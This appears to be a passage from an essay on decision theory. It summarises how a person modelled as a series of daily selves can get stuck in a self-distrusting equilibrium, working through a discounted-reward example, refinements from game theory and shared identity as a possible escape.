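The button-presser's distrust of its other choice was self-fulfilling. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes the same pattern in a man called Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe that his later selves would work hard even after an early night, so he stays up working and is tired the next day. Charlie, the essay's other example, stays up late because she feels guilty about an unproductive day, and this makes the next day unproductive too.

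The essay models such a person as a series of selves, one for each day, who play a game together. They all want the largest total reward, with later rewards discounted exponentially, so they have no conflict like Pierino's. Each self chooses the best action given its beliefs about how later selves will respond. The essay shows that the series can do badly even when all these beliefs are correct.

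Suppose that each day a person can rest and work well, for a reward of 3, work late, for a reward of 2, or do nothing, for a reward of 0. Each day's delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent. Suppose also that the person's self on each day will work late if all earlier selves have done so, but that if any self does otherwise, all later ones will do nothing. Working late forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while a self that rests gets 3 today and nothing afterwards. So each self works late, and each is right about what the others will do. But resting every day would be worth 30, so any of them would gladly modify all the later ones to rest too.

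The threat that sustains this pattern is hard to believe, because if one self did rest, the next could get 3 for itself that day and would have no reason to do nothing. Game theorists often exclude such cases by requiring each player's strategy to be the best response after every history, including ones that never occur. The essay considers that too strict, because people do sometimes carry out punishments that no longer benefit them. Dean's case also doesn't depend on a threat, since going to bed early for the sake of his later selves wastes an evening if they really won't work hard.

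Correct beliefs may be too much to expect. Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-learning to trust*, studies an endless series of agents who each decide whether to trust the next one. Their beliefs only roughly fit how the others behave, like those of a learning method that penalizes complexity.

The essay conjectures that people escape bad patterns through a shared identity more often than through calculation. A recovering alcoholic may stay sober because drinking would conflict with who she now is, without working out how one drink would affect her later choices. If all her selves respect that identity, each can rely on the others. The essay doesn't prove that this works, and an identity can also keep a bad pattern going, as when Dean stays up late because he thinks of himself as hard-working.
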